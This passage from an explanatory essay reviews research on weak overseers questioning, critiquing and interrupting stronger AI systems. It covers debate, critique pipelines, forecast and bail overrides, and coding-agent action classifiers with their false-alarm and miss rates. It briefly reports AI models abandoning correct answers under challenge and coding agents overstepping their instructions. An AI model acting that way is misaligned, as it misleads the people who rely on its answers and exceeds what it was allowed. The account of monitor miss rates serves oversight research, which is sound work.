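The lists may have failed because the questions were poor. Specialists judged that only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert. For the Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry," the list sensibly began with the meaning of the two verbs that differed between the options, but continued with vaguer questions about nuance and idiom. A question is better if at least one possible answer would change the overseer's mind. For example, "At what flow did they measure the 69%?" is a better question than "Is the pump efficient?"

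Longer questioning isn't necessarily better. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were right less often when they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. The extra messages may not have caused the errors, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the original success may have come partly from people simply answering when they knew the answer and copying the chatbot when they didn't.

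### Asking two systems to resolve their disagreement

In a debate, neither side is allowed to concede, so the judge always has to decide. Jiang and colleagues tested a procedure that lets the two systems settle the disagreement themselves. In each round, both look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds. In the pump example, the crux is the flow at which the old pumps were tested, and the first system could concede as soon as it learned that.

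In the study, two much weaker models served as judges for 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right.

| How the final answer was chosen | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
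| Resolving the disagreement | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always the stronger model's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

After a debate, the judges did no better than chance at choosing between the two answers. They did better when the systems argued separately, and letting the systems resolve the disagreement worked best of the three on average. But always taking the stronger model's first answer, without any discussion or judge, would have beaten all three procedures on average. Only the GLM and Kimi pair did better with discussion.

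The judge also did very little overseeing. The two systems reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer 605 out of 607 times. The result is mainly evidence about how well two strong systems can correct each other, and it depends on which systems are used.

By the researchers' count, in a typical round GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer 86% of the time when its own was right and 87% of the time when its own was wrong, so its concessions were almost no evidence of who was right. Kimi switched 27% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so its concessions were some evidence that the other model was right. Before relying on agreement between systems, an overseer should use cases with known answers to check how often each system abandons a right answer.

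With GPT-4o and Claude as the two systems, the weakest judges did about 6 points better when the systems resolved their disagreement than when they debated, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that both systems are honestly trying to find the answer.

### Criticism that the system is free to reject

A weak overseer may be more useful as a critic than as a judge, because a critic does not have to reach the right verdict. It can help by pointing out that something is missing and leaving the stronger system to work out what.

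In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model writes an answer, a weaker model criticises it, and the strong model revises it. With Phi-4 as the strong model and the much smaller Phi-4-mini as the critic, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions (IFEval). Qwen3-8B solved 43 of 60 competition mathematics problems alone and 45 after criticism from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 24 on its own.

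To see how much the quality of the critiques mattered, the researchers gave the strong model four attempts and counted a question as solved if any final answer was right. They then repeated the revisions with critiques chosen in different ways.

| Criticism given to the strong model | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| The weak model's critique of each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
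| One of those critiques, picked at random for all four answers | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| A critique that had spoiled a right answer, where there was one | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, the strong model did worse with bad criticism than with none. On following instructions, it improved a lot even with the critiques chosen for doing harm, which suggests that much of the gain there came from having a second try. The experiment didn't test the strong model revising its answer without a critique, so it doesn't show how much the weak critic added.

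The largest gain came in instruction following, where a critic needs the least expertise. This is one of the checks the office manager could do, as when she noticed that the report covered twenty years but the request said ten.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a fuller version of this arrangement for olympiad proofs. A solver writes a proof, and a verifier checks it step by step and reports the faults, separating errors that break the argument from steps that only lack justification. The verifier's instructions forbid it to correct anything. A further review can remove mistaken complaints from the report.

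The solver then revises the proof but doesn't have to accept every complaint. If it disagrees with one, it is instructed to rewrite the passage to make the misunderstanding less likely to recur. Huang and Yang compare this to an author answering a referee. The procedure accepts a proof only after it passes the verifier five times.

The procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three leading models of the time, far more than the same models solved by choosing the best of 32 attempts. But the verifier was as capable as the solver, and nobody measured how often its complaints were right or how much the right to disagree helped. The pipeline is a good example of how to organise objections, but it isn't evidence that a weak overseer's objections help.

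### Good criticism that changes nothing

A system that can reject bad criticism can also ignore good criticism. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one design, a dedicated reviewer sent comments to a separate solver. In the other, three models openly discussed a shared draft, and all three had to approve it. The dedicated reviewer was more precise than the open discussion but led to worse results.

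When the criticism was correct, the solver changed its next answer 34% of the time, compared with 94% for the discussion group. In one case, the reviewer supplied the corrected answer, but the solver submitted the old one anyway. The discussion group solved 89.2% of the problems, while the solver and reviewer solved 85.2%.

When the criticism was wrong, the stubborn design kept its correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the discussion group.

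Which design is better depends on how often the overseer's objections are correct. Suppose these rates held for the overseer whose flags on a strong system are right 17% of the time. Of 100 objections, the solver would act on about 6 of the 17 correct ones and 7 of the 83 false ones. The discussion group would act on 16 of the correct ones and 24 of the false ones. Some of the changed wrong answers would still be wrong, and most of the changed right answers would become wrong. A weak overseer should therefore prefer a system that is hard to persuade, while one that changes its answers more readily is better for an overseer whose objections are usually right.

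Making the solver acknowledge each criticism in writing backfired. It changed its answer after correct criticism only 18% of the time, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the solver met the requirement by writing acknowledgements without revising its answer. Putting the criticism directly into the material the solver was working from gave a higher final accuracy of 86.3%, although the solver changed its answer after correct criticism less often than in the original design (23%). An overseer should look for a change in the work or a reason for leaving it unchanged, and give no weight to an acknowledgement alone.

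### How to word a question

For the pump report, the office manager might write: "Section 2 assumes an efficiency of 84%, which the data sheet gives for full flow. Section 4 says the pumps usually run at part flow. Does the 18% saving allow for this? If so, keep the figure and say where the calculation accounts for part flow."

The message names the step, gives the evidence and lets the system keep its answer, without proposing a new figure. Some of these choices are better supported than others.

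1. **Point to the exact step.** A precise doubt lets the system check one thing instead of reconsidering everything. Huang and Yang's verifier and the search for a crux both work this way, but neither study compared precise questions with vague ones. Jin and colleagues argue that a general direction can be enough.

2. **Give evidence if you have it.** Tran took errors that had survived a request to answer again and showed the models one sentence from a source. Sentences containing the right answer repaired 67% to 76% of the errors, and sentences without it repaired 2% to 12%. Unhelpful sentences also broke up to 70% of right answers, so an overseer shouldn't paste in a source just because it is on the same subject.

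3. **Don't suggest an answer you can't support.** Tran's results on named answers are the best evidence for this. If the overseer has worked out a figure from inputs on the page, as with the £108,000, it can show the calculation.

4. **Say that the answer may stand.** Telling the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong kept breaks down to 5 in 200, but there were no fixes at all. Tran attached this sentence to a plain request to answer again, not to an objection, so the result doesn't show whether it would protect a right answer from a specific but mistaken doubt.

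5. **Ask for reasons without asking for a new answer.** In another of Jittham's conditions, the models listed three reasons for their verdict and three against it, then judged again. Average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 56.9%. An overseer can avoid this loss by asking for the explanation in a separate session and keeping the original output. Jittham also suggests training models to hold their position when they are confident, and telling them whether a challenge is a correction or a preference, but hasn't tested either idea.

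6. **Ask once.** Repeating the question rarely helps. Of 81 wrong answers that had survived one request to answer again, Qwen2.5-7B corrected only three by the tenth turn of the conversation.

If the answer changes, the overseer should keep both versions, because a change doesn't show that the first answer was wrong. After Tran's bare objection, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one about six times as often as the reverse. The system's explanation may contain something the overseer can check, such as a missing source or a corrected sum. If it doesn't, the overseer should choose between the answers with a rule it has already tested, or send both to a better-informed referee.

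An overseer can test its own wording in the same way. It asks the system the question about 100 past outputs known to be right and 100 with planted errors, then counts how many right outputs the system breaks and how many wrong ones it fixes. When 17% of the overseer's flags are correct, the question has to fix wrong outputs at almost five times the rate at which it breaks right ones. A question that fixed 40% of the wrong outputs and broke 5% of the right ones would pass, with about 7 fixes and 4 breaks for every 100 flags. If it broke 10% of the right ones, there would be about 8 breaks, and the overseer would do better not to ask it.

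## Editing expert text and overriding expert forecasts

In most of the experiments so far, AI models corrected one another. People have been correcting experts and formulas for much longer, and some employers keep both the original and the corrected version, so researchers can check which was more accurate.

### Changing sales forecasts

Companies use software to forecast sales of each product. The software projects past sales forward and usually has no information about upcoming promotions, so staff review its forecasts and change some of them. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a retailer and three manufacturers of food, medicines and cleaning products.

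They report that staff changed 75% of the forecasts on average, but this figure describes the manufacturers better than the whole dataset. The manufacturers changed 61% to 92% of their forecasts and the retailer changed 8% to 14%, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same companies. The retailer supplied most of the data, so staff changed only 19% of all 66,068 forecasts.

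The usual measure of error here is the gap between the forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. At the manufacturers, the changes lowered the average error by 3.6 percentage points. That modest gain combines a large improvement from cutting forecasts with a loss from raising them:

| Manufacturers' changes | Number | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
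|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increases | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Cuts | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

The median error fell even for increases, but some increases overshot so badly that the average error rose. If the manufacturers had made only the cuts, the average error across these forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, since forecasters hear about promotions from sales and marketing colleagues who expect them to work. They don't recommend banning increases, because promotions often do raise sales.

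Changing a forecast reduces the error only if actual sales are closer to the new figure than to the old one. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units and a manager raises this to 650. The change helps only if sales exceed 625, the midpoint. If the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 units to 70. If it sells 620, the manager was right that the forecast was too low, but the error still grows, from 20 to 30.

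About a third of the manufacturers' increases to forecasts were in the wrong direction, a third were in the right direction but too large, and a third were too small. The increases that were too small reduced the error by 16 points on average, while those in the wrong direction added 44. A forecaster with good news about a product should therefore usually raise the forecast by less than the news seems to justify.

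An overseer can make an output worse by correcting it towards a different goal. When staff at the retailer raised the forecasts, the average error doubled, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff had often been estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is more than likely sales. The error measure was therefore unfair to them, but anyone who read their figures as sales forecasts would still have been misled.

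### Why large changes did better than small ones

Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size for each company and direction, then counted how often sales moved the way the forecaster expected.

| Type of change | Right direction, manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small cut | 63% | 77% |
| Large cut | 79% | 82% |

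Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that a large change takes courage, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. A forecaster therefore tends to make one only with solid information that the software lacks, such as a confirmed order or a lost customer. Many small changes had no such basis. Some forecasters seemed to adjust numbers to show that they were doing their job, and a consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts they discussed early, before they got tired.

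If this explanation is right, a large change is only a sign that the forecaster has good information, and a forecaster with a vague hunch would gain nothing by making a bigger one. The explanation is partly a guess, because none of the four companies kept useful records of why it made its changes.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a later analysis, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Cuts, especially large ones, again did better than increases. But this time the evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information missing from the software was weak, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a summary of this work, lists a large error in the previous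 forecast as one prompt for a change. Correcting the changed forecasts for the forecasters' usual bias improved them.

These forecasters had an easier job than someone overseeing a strong AI system, because the forecasts they corrected left more room for improvement. At the retailer, using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have beaten both the software and the staff. If people gain this little from correcting a mediocre forecast, an overseer needs a good reason to expect more from correcting an excellent one.

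### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant goes free until trial or waits in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city on the east coast. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime (together called misconduct). A simple formula gave points for factors such as age and previous arrests, and recommended release or detention.

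Judges could override the formula for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. By the study's estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better. Overall, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the formula had chosen the same number of people to release.

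The study also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by drawing names at random. That figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 97%.

### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows whether the judge was right to detain him. This is a problem for the comparison, because the formula would have released some of the people the judges detained. If the researchers had assumed that every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, no judge would have done worse than the formula. If they had assumed that none would have, 98% of the judges would have done worse.

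The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which determined which judge each defendant got. Judges working similar shifts therefore saw similar defendants, but some released nearly everyone with a low risk score, while others released fewer.

1. Take all defendants whose risk score is below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, find the share of these defendants that the judge released, and the misconduct rate among them.
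3. Plot one against the other, draw a line through the points, and extend it to where a judge would release 100%. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including people who stayed in jail.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to get the formula's misconduct rate for each share of defendants released.

Suppose that judges who release 80%, 90% and 95% of a group see misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 13.5%. The line through these points reaches 14% at full release. The effect of a judge's overrides is then

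> judge's misconduct rate − formula's estimated misconduct rate when it releases the same share of defendants

Comparing the judge and the formula at the same release rate separates leniency from accuracy. A judge who agrees with the formula about who is riskier, but wants to release more people, scores zero.

For all defendants, the line reached 14.7% at full release. Among defendants the judges released, the rate was 15.9%. So the judges may have jailed people who were slightly less risky than those they released, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

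The main result depends little on how far the line extends. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the formula. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91%.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges differed from the others in how they handled information that the formula left out. They overrode the formula about as often as the others and treated the information in it in much the same way.

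The weaker judges were more likely than the better judges to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, which did little to predict their risk. They were also more likely to release people whose file listed a real warning sign, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money.

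The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After they handled the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. An AI overseer that keeps earlier cases in its context might make the same mistake, which would be easy to test for.

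Years of experience, a law degree and time as a prosecutor did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The best predictor was a judge's own record. After adjusting for noise, performance in the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half. A court that wanted to keep the useful overrides could therefore allow them only from judges with a good record. It would need many cases from each judge, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them reliably.

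### Workers who caught a faulty score

Evidence from child-welfare screening is more favourable to people who override a tool. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, a tool has given the worker a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. The county later discovered that the tool had sometimes shown the wrong score because it read zeros in place of a family's real records.

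*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether workers followed the tool blindly, and found that they followed it less often when its score was wrong. A longer version of the study with the same title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) analysed 10,946 reports from after the tool's launch. When the displayed score was too low, workers were more likely to send an investigator than in comparable cases with a correct score. The families they investigated were also more likely to be offered services or have an old case reopened, which suggests that the workers had recognised a real risk.

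They could do this because they had heard the call and could still open the correct records. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records without it.

The fault wasn't random, so the affected families may have differed in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. The two versions of the study disagree about the highest scores, for which a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close a report without an investigation. The 2020 paper says that workers resisted wrong scores even then, but the longer version found signs, based on only 41 cases, that they went along with mistaken flags of this kind.

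*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another US county, where teams of social workers could consult a similar score for some families but not for others. Children whose families' scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The teams didn't choose which families to investigate by score alone. Their notes suggest that having the score let them think more about what it left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

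Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams using the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to estimate this indirectly, because the law and practical concerns ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

These workers may have done so much better than the bail judges because the two groups had different information. The hotline workers had a caller's fresh account of what was happening to a child, and the score used only past records. The judges usually decided from a printed report before speaking to the defendant. The report contained some facts that the formula didn't use, but most of the judges used them badly. The studies also measured success in different ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

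### A hundred experiments on people working with AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The comparison across such different experiments uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

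| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |

In one experiment in the collection, the AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. Without help, people scored 55% on the reviews. With the AI's help they scored 69%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% without help and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it.

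Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and their results varied widely, so these averages can't predict how a particular person will do with a current system. But nothing in the table suggests that giving a person the final say will improve a stronger system's output.

People and AI can still do better together if neither has the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Pooled diagnoses from both were more accurate than those from either alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. This fits the earlier results on selection, where two parties answered separately and a rule combined their answers.

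Vaccaro and colleagues also separated decisions from creative work, such as writing a text or making an image. When people and AI worked together, decisions got worse (−0.27) and creative work got better (+0.19), but the creative gain is based on only 34 results and could be chance. It is therefore unclear whether editing follows the same pattern as forecasts and bail decisions.

### Unnecessary changes to a text

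Many translators now correct machine-translated drafts, which is known as post-editing. In *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) checked every change that five students made to English–Finnish machine translations. Most of the changes were correct, but 34% were unnecessary. They also discuss a 2013 study by de Almeida, in which up to 25% of changes were matters of preference.

An unnecessary change to a translation may only waste time, but each one, like the small tweaks to sales forecasts, is another chance to introduce a mistake. In *On the correctness of machine translation* (2015), Koponen and Salmi had people edit translated texts without seeing the English originals. They cite this experiment and de Almeida's as evidence that editors can leave mistakes in and add new ones.

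Someone who edits a specialist's report has a similar handicap, because she sees the sentences but not the data or reasoning behind them. Copy-editors have long handled this with the author query, a note asking what the author meant, and they leave the sentence as it is. The author, who has the missing information, then makes the change or explains why none is needed.

These studies are small and involve machine translations, which have more obvious faults than a specialist's prose. They show that editors make unnecessary changes, but we can't infer from them how often a professional copy-editor damages an expert's meaning.

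### Edits that make a claim too strong

The editor who changed "not significantly different" to "the same" turned a cautious statement into a firm one. A second reader, possibly an AI model, could catch such changes by comparing the two versions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on this task in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

The researchers made small edits to sentences to make each one claim more than its evidence supported. Some edits widened the claim's scope (the range of cases it covered), and others raised its strength (how firmly it was stated for each case). Three people checked every edit without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers kept the 246 edits that a majority recognised as overstatements. The models then graded the sentences, and an edit counted as detected if it changed the model's verdict.

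| Edit | Invented example | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: stronger quantity | "some farms" becomes "most farms" | 45% |
| Scope: neighbouring subject added | "wheat" becomes "wheat and barley" | 45% |
| Scope: one result becomes a general fact | "yields rose" becomes "yields rise" | 36% |
| Scope: wider population | "farms in Kent" becomes "farms in England" | 30% |
| Strength: condition removed | "in dry years" disappears | 38% |
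| Strength: emphasis added | "higher" becomes "much higher" | 24% |
| Strength: hedge removed | "may raise" becomes "raises" | 21% |

On average, the models noticed 38% of the scope edits and 26% of the strength edits. They also changed their verdict on 5.5% of harmless edits, such as changes in word order. The best of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, noticed 56% of the overstatements, and the worst noticed 9%. Most of the models are small, so a frontier model might do much better.

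Suppose that 10 of an editor's 100 changes overstate a claim. At the average rates, a model would flag about 3 of those and 5 of the harmless ones. About 7 of the 92 changes it passed would be overstatements. The flags are worth following up, but a pass only lowers the chance that a change is an overstatement from 10% to about 8%.

Asking an AI editor to be accurate may not help either. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Peters and Chin-Yee, which found that models told to be accurate overgeneralised more. Chen and colleagues suspect, but haven't yet tested, that models remove hedges and conditions to make text sound accurate, because hedges and conditions sound like uncertainty.

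### A procedure for editing an expert

This procedure applies the evidence above to text. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Find out what the author and the readers want from the edit.** The retailer's staff show what can happen when the people who change a figure and those who use it have different aims.
2. **Give a reason for every change before making it.** Fildes and Goodwin recommend this for forecasts. If the only reason is that the new version sounds nicer, leave the sentence alone.
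3. **Compare the facts in the old and new versions.** Look at quantities, conditions, hedges, technical terms and words about cause. If any of them has changed, restore the original or ask the author.
4. **Make the change yourself only if the sentence has one possible meaning and your version keeps it.** Spelling, grammar and repeated words usually qualify.
5. **Turn other doubts into queries.** Name the exact words and say what is unclear. If the author is an AI system, keep its original text too, since it may give way to a mistaken query.
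6. **Show the author every change.** Count how many the author reverses, by type, and stop making the types that often come back. Authors miss things too, so have another specialist check a sample of the changes that they accepted.

### One paragraph, edited

Here is an invented paragraph by a water scientist:

> We sampled 26 streams biweekly, 14 beside farmland and 12 beside forest, between March and and October. The mean nitrate concentrations was 6.0 mg/l beside farmland, 300% higher than the 2.0 mg/l beside forest. In catchments with sandy soil, the difference may reflect fertiliser run-off. Nitrate was not detected in two of the forest streams. After adjustment for rainfall, farmland was still associated with higher concentrations. The nitrate load was similar in the two groups.

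The editor writes well but knows no chemistry. The table lists the changes she might want to make.

| Possible change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the second "and" in "and and" | Make | The repeated word adds nothing. |
| "concentrations was" to "concentration was" | Make | This corrects the grammar and leaves the figures alone. |
| "biweekly" to "every two weeks" | Query | The word can also mean twice a week, and only the author knows which is true. |
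| "300% higher" to "200% higher" | Query | Going from 2.0 to 6.0 is a rise of 200%, but the mistake could be in either concentration. |
| Cut "In catchments with sandy soil" | Leave | The explanation would then cover every kind of soil. |
| "may reflect" to "reflects" | Leave | The author is offering a possible explanation, and the edit would present it as established. |
| "Nitrate was not detected in" to "There was no nitrate in" | Leave | A test can miss very small amounts. |
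| "was still associated with" to "still caused" | Leave | Something else about farmland streams could explain the difference. |
| "load" to "concentration", for consistency | Query | The words may mean different things, and the new sentence would contradict the second one. |

Her query about the percentage could read: "Going from 2.0 to 6.0 is a rise of 200%. Could you check the percentage and both concentrations?"

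Suppose the author replies that the forest figure should have been 1.5 mg/l. The 300% was therefore right, and changing it to 200% would have added a second error. The author also explains that they sampled twice a week, and that load means the total amount of nitrate a stream carries in a day. The forest streams carried about four times as much water, so the loads were similar despite the different concentrations. The editor adds a short definition of "load" for readers who, like her, didn't know how it differs from concentration.

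## Stopping or correcting an agent while it works

If the editor gets a sentence wrong, the water scientist can restore it before publication. But when an AI agent refunds a customer or deletes a database, the action has already taken effect by the time anyone can judge the result. To prevent a mistake, an overseer has to decide whether to step in before it knows how the run will end, and it may face that decision many times in one run.

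### How small false-alarm rates add up

Suppose an overseer checks an agent at 17 points in a run and wrongly objects 2% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that a good run finishes without an interruption is

> 0.98^17 = 0.71

The overseer therefore interrupts about 29% of good runs. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per check. Real checks are rarely independent, because an overseer that finds one step odd will often find the next one odd too. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs, so the true share of good runs interrupted would probably be between 2% and 29%.

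Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for checks on a coding agent's actions. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed about 7% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A slower second check of the blocked actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm. Long tasks would often fail for no reason if every false alarm ended the session, so the classifier instead sends its refusal back to the agent with an explanation. The agent then looks for another way, and a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Cursor, which sells a coding agent with a similar check, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the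 actions it reviews, but that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

### Checking only what the agent cannot undo

An overseer can also reduce false alarms by checking less often, for example by checking only irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate about a million agent actions, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would need 8 checks instead of 1,000. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of interrupting a good run would fall from near certainty to 15%.

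Some irreversible actions are wrong only because the agent takes them too early. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that cancel a flight to rebook it, then discover that there is no suitable alternative. An overseer can see that the agent hasn't looked for another flight and tell it to search first, even if the overseer doesn't know whether one exists.

Asking a person to confirm every action works badly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic hid one dangerous command among the requests in each session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and people may be more careful with their own files than with a test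 environment. But the decline within a session is a good reason to save confirmation requests for the few actions that matter most.

### Scoring an intervention by replaying the run

When an overseer stops an agent, nobody sees what the agent would have achieved otherwise. In a simulation, researchers can run the task both with and without the interruption. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA*, using the simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents handled tasks such as compensating a customer for late deliveries. The tasks contained traps, like an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name. An agent couldn't undo a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or its declaration that the task was finished.

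Five AI overseers each watched 87 recorded runs, 62 that had failed and 25 that had succeeded, without knowing which were which. Before each irreversible action, about 17 times per run, the overseer either let the action go ahead or replaced it with another. It could intervene only once in a run and couldn't send the agent a message. Canale and Soulis scored each intervention as follows:

1. Restore the simulation to its exact state before the action.
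2. Carry out the overseer's replacement and let the same agent finish the task. Do this five times.
3. Restore the simulation again, carry out the agent's original action and let the agent finish. Do this five times too.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first, then take off 5 points for the interruption.

A run without an intervention scores zero.

The third step is needed because agents don't do the same thing every time. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agents' own actions from random points in the failed runs, 28% of the continuations succeeded. An overseer that contributed nothing could have appeared to cause those recoveries.

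In a companion test, 13 models read each failed run to the end and chose one action to replace. In one run, the agent had issued several refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five continuations, compared with one of five after its original email. Another model replaced the refund just before the email, raising it from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent never succeeded after that change, compared with three times out of five after its own refund, so the replacement scored −60 points.

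### What the five overseers achieved

The net scores are averages over all 87 runs. The gains on failing runs leave out the 5-point charge.

| Overseer | Net score | Gain on failing runs | Failing runs interrupted | Good runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 (4%) |
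| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 (12%) |

The difference between the top two could be chance. All five interrupted nearly every failing run, so they differed mostly in whether the replacement worked. GPT-6 Luna interrupted 32% of the good runs, about what a 2% false-alarm rate at each of 17 independent checks would produce.

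The false alarms did almost no damage here. The overseer had usually replaced the agent's refund or email with its own, and the agent still completed the task. Most of the points lost to false alarms came from the 5-point deduction.

These scores also depend on a sample in which 71% of the runs were failing. If the agents had succeeded 95% of the time, the overseers had kept the same rates, and each false alarm had subtracted 5 points and done no other harm, Gemini's net score would have fallen to about 1.7 points and GPT-6 Luna's to just below zero.

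GPT-6.1 Sol came last even though it was good at explaining failures afterwards. In the companion test, its replacements raised the success rate by 45.2 points, close to the best model's 51.3. When it watched the same 62 runs live, the gain was 14.5 points smaller, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The other three overseers that took both tests showed no clear difference between them.

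Sol's live interventions came early, and on failing runs 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other overseers. After reading, the agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. In the companion test, Sol knew the run had failed and could place its correction where the mistake was. An organisation choosing an overseer should therefore test it on live runs, because an overseer that explains past failures well may not intervene well during a run.

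The experiment provides less evidence about weak overseers of strong agents, because all the agents were small models working without extended reasoning, while the overseers reasoned before each decision. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the second-best overseer, had itself produced 41 of the 62 failing runs as an agent. The experiment's main contribution is its method of measurement, which would work equally well with a stronger agent.

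Such a test would need many more runs. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, the most reliable of their agents. In 210 attempts they found only three tasks that it failed repeatedly, and on replay it succeeded at those at least 60% of the time. With an agent this reliable, retrying may fix much of what an overseer would otherwise try to correct.

### When an accurate alarm still does harm

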